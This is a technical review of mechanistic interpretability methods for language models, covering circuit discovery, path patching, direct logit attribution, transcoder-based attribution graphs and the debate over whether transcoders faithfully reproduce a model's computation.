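All of these tests left the MLP layers intact, so the 87% includes whatever the MLP layers compute. Replacing any single MLP layer after the first with its average made little difference, but replacing all eleven together reduced the mean logit difference to −1.1. Performance therefore depends on these layers as a group, and the circuit leaves their role unexplained.

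One of the researchers later tried a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that should be irrelevant under an explanation with one from another prompt. When the explanation included any MLP layer along the circuit's paths, the mean logit difference was 1.85, about half of the original. When it included only direct connections between the circuit's heads, the mean was 22% of the original. In both cases, the standard deviation across prompts was 2.13, larger than the mean.

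The researchers also said that the circuit probably differs slightly between sentence templates. The full model's logit difference varies by about 40% from prompt to prompt, and they have no good explanation for this. Averaging over all templates, as their experiments do, would hide such differences.

### Reuse on a second task

A circuit would be more useful if the model used the same heads for other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 24 layers. They first found much the same circuit there for the name task, then used path patching on a task about coloured objects. After one worked example, a prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the pencil's colour. The model always named one of the three colours, but chose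 the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. This gave 32 different heads across the two tasks, 25 of which (78%) appear in both circuits. The circuits share most of the heads that detect repetition and most of those that copy the answer. They differ mainly in what guides the copying. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads gather information about the object in question and direct the copying heads towards its colour. The overlap depends on the 2% threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure it.

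A head's class doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the logit difference. In the name task, the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower it, but L19H1, the negative head in GPT-2 medium, raises it by attending to the second "John" and lowering that name's logit. Path patching to the logits ranked L19H1 as the most important head in GPT-2 medium.

On the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over several colours, including the correct one, and L19H1 was mostly inactive. The researchers forced all four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5% accuracy, and changing only L19H1 gave 78.1%.

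The researchers needed to know the right answer to decide which colours were wrong, so this does not make the model better at the task. The gain from L19H1 is also unsurprising, since the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The copying heads provide stronger evidence for reuse. After the change, they attended less to the wrong colours and their direct logit attributions roughly tripled, as expected if the model reuses the name-task circuit.

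### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) began by applying direct logit attribution to the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. This model has 80 layers of 64 heads, so patching its 5,200 heads and MLP layers separately would take thousands of runs. They used multiple-choice questions from six MMLU topics to study how the model gets from the content of the correct answer to its letter, A, B, C or D. Smaller models can't do this. With letters as answers, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, close to chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%.

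For 128 prompts, researchers computed each component's contribution to the correct letter relative to its average contribution to the four letters, holding the final normalization layer's divisor fixed. Only 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) made up 80% of all positive contributions. The researchers then ran the model on one question but replaced these components' outputs with those from a question with a different answer. In most cases the model switched to the other question's letter, which shows that attribution had found a small set of components that together control the answer.

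Attribution was a worse guide to individual components. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 one at a time, their total effects matched their attributions only loosely. The two components with the highest attributions had total effects much smaller than those attributions. Using another prompt as the baseline probably does not explain this, because patching from a prompt with a different answer tends to give a larger effect than the attribution, as in the earlier example with swapped names. The researchers suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, but they did not test this.

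L24H18 showed the opposite mismatch, with a total effect much larger than its attribution. It attends to the text of the correct answer and passes information to the queries of later heads, which then attend to the matching letter and copy it. Like the S-inhibition heads, it matters mainly because it determines where other heads attend.

The researchers also tested their explanation on new kinds of prompts. They suspected that the copying heads look for "the nth item in a list", and found that three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve their effect on ordinary questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore rely on both the order of the answers and the specific letters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a post about the study, Nanda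 writes that the standard techniques kept working at this size but that finding the circuit took many months of manual work.

### Ranking components in a symbolic regression model

Van Breda and Acar (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits numerical data. The model's encoder processes the data, and its decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time. The researchers searched the encoder for circuits responsible for symbols such as "sin".

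Their own method, PATCHES, tests whole sets of components by replacing the outputs of all the others with substitute values, and selects for small sets that preserve performance. For "sin", it found a circuit of 57 components. They compared this with a method they call direct logit attribution, which patches each component separately, ranks the components by the change in the logit, and restores them in that order to a fully patched encoder. Restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the method had to restore nearly every component to match the model.

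The comparison patches a component and reruns the model, which measures the component's total effect. It does not test direct logit attribution in the sense of a projection onto the unembedding direction. Such a projection would make little sense here, because the encoder's output affects the formula only through further layers in the decoder.

The experiment shows why a ranking of individual components can make a poor circuit. If two components back each other up, removing only one has little effect, so both rank low. The last component in a chain also does nothing useful until the earlier ones are restored. This second problem affects projections too. In the name task, a list ranked by attribution would start with the name movers, but without the S-inhibition heads they would lack the information that determines which name to copy.

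Such a ranking also has no natural cutoff. Van Breda and Acar stopped when performance came within 10 percentage points of the full model's, but they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary and that another could give a circuit of a very different size. Their 28 circuits each contain 40% to 78% of the encoder's components, and only 13 passed all of their tests.

### A working procedure

Together, these studies suggest using attribution to propose components and interventions to test them:

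1. Choose a logit difference and compute attributions at the final position over many prompts. Keep the large negative contributions as well as the positive ones.
2. Use attention patterns and OV weights to form a hypothesis about what each of the selected heads does.
3. Patch paths into those heads' queries, keys and values to find the components that control them, and repeat the search from there.
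4. Ablate a whole class of heads and compute the attributions again, to reveal backups.
5. Run the circuit with everything else ablated, then remove groups of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compare the results.
6. Test the finished circuit on prompts that played no part in the search.

Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, so step 5 is more informative when repeated for circuits of several sizes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. On the name task, both reached 85% faithfulness with circuits of the same size, but the standard model needed a much larger circuit to close the remaining gap. A claim that one model has a simpler circuit than another can therefore depend on the faithfulness threshold.

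For step 6, *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses 100 prompts to find a circuit, 100 new prompts of the same kind to test it, and 100 more with distracting objects or places. Results on new prompts are only meaningful when compared with the score on the original ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used gradient scores to select 5% of GPT-2's edges for the two-person name task. The circuit's faithfulness was −0.62 on prompts with three people, but it was only 0.07 on the two-person prompts, so the circuit had already failed on the task it was selected for.

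The new prompts should include some that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published name-task heads as its reference and examines whether circuits explain a model's errors as well as its successes. GPT-2 small is right so often on the original prompts that a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.3% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

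## Attribution graphs built from learned features

The circuit for the name task consists of attention heads and does not explain what the MLP layers compute. Attribution graphs include these computations by replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute whose units, called features, are meant to be interpretable. A graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the predicted token.

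### Why transcoders make attribution linear

Tracing a sparse autoencoder's feature back to an earlier layer requires a convention for dividing the output of the MLP layer's neurons among their inputs. A transcoder avoids the need for one because it predicts the MLP layer's output directly from the layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the use of transcoders for tracing circuits through MLP layers.

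Each feature $i$ has an input vector $r_i$, an activation $f_i$ and an output vector $d_i$. The activation is a nonlinear function of the dot product of $r_i$ with the MLP layer's input, and the feature adds $f_i d_i$ to the layer's output. The nonlinearity therefore acts on one feature at a time. If the attention patterns and normalisation scales are frozen, the path from one feature's output to the next feature's input is linear.

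The neurons of an ordinary, ungated MLP layer have the same form as transcoder features, so a graph of neurons would be just as linear. The advantage of transcoders is that a training penalty keeps most of their features at zero on any given token, and the active ones are usually easier to label than neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $f^{\ell}$ contains the activations of the features at layer $\ell$, and $\hat m^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, then

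$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f^{k} .$$

JumpReLU outputs its input if the input exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat m^{\ell} - m^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\, f_i^{\ell}\big).$$

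Here $d_i^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the output vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for 18L, an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The graph for one prompt

Replacing the MLP outputs with their reconstructions gives a replacement model. Its errors accumulate across layers, so Ameisen and colleagues correct them for each prompt. They run the original model, freeze its attention patterns and normalisation scales, and record the difference $m^{\ell} - \hat m^{\ell}$ at every layer and position. Adding these differences back as constants gives the local replacement model, whose activations and logits exactly match the original's on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the features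 are right.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, reconstruction errors and candidate output tokens. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any explanation that reaches one stops there. The edge from feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; r_t ,$$

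where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is now the vector that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$ per unit of activation. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries that vector to the place where $t$ reads, along the residual stream and through every chain of attention heads on the way. It leaves out routes through other features, which have edges of their own.

Leaving biases aside, the input to feature $t$ is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

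$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad f_t = \text{JumpReLU}(h_t).$$

The first equation is linear in the earlier features' activations, but the second is nonlinear. The input to each logit is also an exact sum, with the unembedding direction replacing $r_t$ and the final scale frozen. An edge from a feature to a logit therefore includes the feature's direct logit attribution, plus any contribution that later heads carry to the logit with their attention patterns fixed.

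Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 4 at the token "Jordan", and a "basketball" feature reads the residual stream at the last token. A head at the last token puts half of its attention on "Jordan". The first feature writes to the stream at two layers before this head. If the head put all of its attention on "Jordan", each unit of the first feature's activation would add 0.8 to the second feature's input through one layer and 0.2 through the other. The weight between the two features is therefore $0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5$, and the edge is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. An error node adds another 0.5, so the "basketball" feature has an input of 2.5. If its threshold is 1, the input exceeds it and the activation is also 2.5. With a weight of 0.6 to the "basketball" logit, the feature contributes $2.5 \times 0.6 = 1.5$ to that logit.

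Multiplying along the path attributes $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ of the 1.5 contribution to the "Michael Jordan" feature and 0.3 to the error. But deleting the "Michael Jordan" feature would leave the "basketball" feature with an input of 0.5, below its threshold, so it would switch off and the logit would fall by the full 1.5. The edges describe the recorded input exactly but don't predict what happens when a feature crosses its threshold.

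### Pruning

Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs of each node to add up to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

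In the example, 80% of the input to the "basketball" feature comes from the "Michael Jordan" feature. If the "basketball" feature supplied 60% of the input to the logit, the "Michael Jordan" feature's influence on the logit through it would be $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Because this calculation ignores signs, two edges with weights 3 and −2.9 both count as highly influential even though they nearly cancel.

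The default settings keep the nodes that make up about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that make up about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The table shows the effect of the node threshold on the graph for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from known nodes rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

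| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes", such as one made of three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts. This takes a lot of work and involves judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

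### Testing a graph on addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36+59 contains two main routes to the answer. Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and promote sums that end in 5. Others respond to the approximate size of the numbers and promote sums near 92, so together the two routes favour 95.

To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in the original model and checked the effects on later features and on the answer. They set each group's activations to the negative of their original values, because setting them to zero often had too little effect. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both final digits were 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

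Such tests are easier to pass than they look. When attention is frozen, a feature's direct effect on another feature's input is linear and follows from the same weights as the edge, so an experiment will almost certainly confirm it. The experiment is informative when it tests whether the change then spreads to further features and the output as the graph predicts. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect, so the results support the graph's main paths better than its individual edges.

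### How well the graphs describe the model

When the largest transcoder for 18L replaced the MLP layers without error corrections, it reproduced the original model's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. This figure does not describe ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues filtered the prompts, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as prompts from The Pile. They kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku.

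The researchers also use a replacement score to measure how much the error nodes leave unexplained. This score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. They report both scores for 18L on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
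|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On this one prompt, 39% of the influence in the cross-layer graph starts at error nodes. The gap between the two kinds of transcoder is much larger for the replacement score because errors enter at every step. If a fifth of each node's input came from errors, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps and 41% after four. In graphs of another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

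Ablations show how well the graphs predict the original model's behavior. When each feature in the graph was ablated on 20 prompts, the size of the change in later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ablated feature's influence on them in the graph. Influence along all paths also predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges alone did.

A stricter test compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 40%. The responses differed considerably more after further layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation scales are partly responsible. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the test doesn't measure error from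 changes in attention.

How often a graph is useful is harder to measure. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a secondary summary of the Anthropic work, reports that graphs give satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. This figure is a rough judgement of usefulness, and a satisfying graph can still be wrong.

Some failures are easy to recognise. When a request to write malware was disguised with odd capitals and misspellings, nearly all nodes at those tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's suppression can matter. In Haiku, "can't answer" features stay off when the model recognises a name, and explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why they were off. Features can also be too specific. Across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on every prompt.

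### Explaining where heads attend

Like the path expansion, these graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why a head attends to a particular token. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directed attention to "Sally".

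Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by expanding attention scores into pairs of features instead of pairs of components. The expansion works because a score before the softmax is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the stream at either position when the other is fixed. Writing each stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error gives

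$$S_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_{a,i}\, f_{b,j}\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b + (\text{terms with biases or errors}),$$

where $f_{a,i}$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the attending position $i$, and $f_{b,j}$ is that of feature $b$ at the source position $j$. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the weight between the features is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With normalisation frozen, the terms add up exactly to the score. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, the matrix also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

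We also need to know which heads an edge uses. Two transcoder features many layers apart can interact through an enormous number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and linking features only in neighbouring layers. The part of an edge from $s$ to $t$ that passes through head $h$ is then

$$f_s\, f_t\, \big(d_t^{\top} W^h d_s\big)\, A^h ,$$

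where $W^h$ contains the head's output-value weights and $A^h$ is its attention weight between the two positions.

These additions revealed a mechanism that the earlier graphs would have missed. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, similar features at "banana" influenced features for true or false statements, through different heads. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this.

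One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it did not. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the first group's scores and lowered the second's, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads, shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

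Splitting the scores doesn't fully explain the attention pattern. A head may attend to "banana" because its score there is high or because something lowered the scores elsewhere. The necessary terms are available, but researchers have to search for the important negative ones by hand. Kamath and colleagues did not determine how position affects attention in the "Aunt Sally" example, where the model should prefer the most recent matching name.

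Using autoencoders on the residual stream also has a drawback, since attribution between their features has to pass through the original MLP layers again, where it is no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues accept this because the alternatives they tried had larger reconstruction errors. Error nodes are still a problem, and in a multiple-choice question they obscured how the model worked out which answer was correct.

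Another approach replaces the attention layers too. The research group OpenMOSS adds sparse attention units to the transcoders and calls the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B and show which pairs of features determine a unit's attention.

### Open tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for any model with trained transcoders, displays them and lets users test them by changing features. Three months later, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode.

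Training the transcoders is the most computationally demanding step. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for this purpose, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Its graphs for this model and GPT-2 had replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness scores of around 0.95. Both scores are higher than those for the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better.

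Researchers have also extended the method beyond text. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applied it to protein language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers in an image generator with transcoders. The resulting images kept their overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

The advantage of cross-layer transcoders does not seem to carry over to every type of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer transcoders classified images about as well as separate transcoders for each layer. Both worked well in late layers but deteriorated when they replaced every layer at every position.

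### The same output by a different computation

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP layer's outputs by a different computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that comparing outputs can't show whether this has happened, because two mechanisms that always give the same output would look equally faithful. This problem also affects *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which found no circuit for one task in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The replacement model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain the missing circuit. But the transcoders could have left out the circuit and produced its effect in another way.

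Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case where this clearly happens. The model takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector independently, and a transcoder can reproduce this computation exactly with two features per entry. Olah then made one vector, with ones in the first three entries and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects the whole vector and outputs it. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three.

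On the repeated vector, the transcoder produces the same output as the model, but the output has different causes. In the model, a small change to the first entry affects only the first output, while in the transcoder it can affect all three. Olah tried penalising differences between the model's and the transcoder's Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output responds to small changes in each input. The penalty removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three entries remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary.

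A single-layer transcoder has limited room to diverge from the original model's computation, because it must produce the right output after one nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder has more. Suppose a "Copenhagen" feature in layer 1 causes layer 5 to write "Denmark". A cross-layer transcoder could let the "Copenhagen" feature write "Denmark" directly to layer 5's output, which matches the original output but skips a step. Deleting "Copenhagen" from the residual stream just before layer 5 would then remove "Denmark" in the original model, but the graph would predict no change.

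The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors, joined end to end as one long vector. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is 2. Four separate features would each incur a penalty for length 1, or 4 in total where the penalty is roughly linear. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a small logical model with a known circuit that such transcoders can turn several successive steps into a sum of single steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about capitals, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other across layers in their per-layer transcoders, but not in the cross-layer graph. The shorter paths that make these graphs easier to read may therefore partly misrepresent the computation.

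In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found many features whose input and output vectors closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These "neuron features" generally account for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but are much rarer in early ones.

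In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. These other features also varied more between training runs. In one layer, two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random starting values, had only about 22,000 closely matching features. This is strong evidence that many features depend on how the transcoder was trained. The low Jacobian similarity is harder to interpret, since Olah argues that a good transcoder should not match the Jacobian perfectly when a model stores several concepts in the same neurons.

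Some evidence also favours transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors had a 53% higher cosine similarity to the true ones than a sparse autoencoder's did. However, the model was built from the kind of units that transcoders are designed to find.

Neurons avoid the problem because they are part of the original model. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were much worse replacements than transcoders when they kept only the strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, but found that neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders after they added a trained linear correction to the output.

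Transcoder features still have some advantages over neurons. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but the neuron's weaker ones often mix unrelated meanings. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while neurons almost never did. Some transcoders also gave graphs with higher replacement scores than neurons did at practical levels of sparsity. A researcher can build both graphs for the same prompt and first test the steps on which they disagree.
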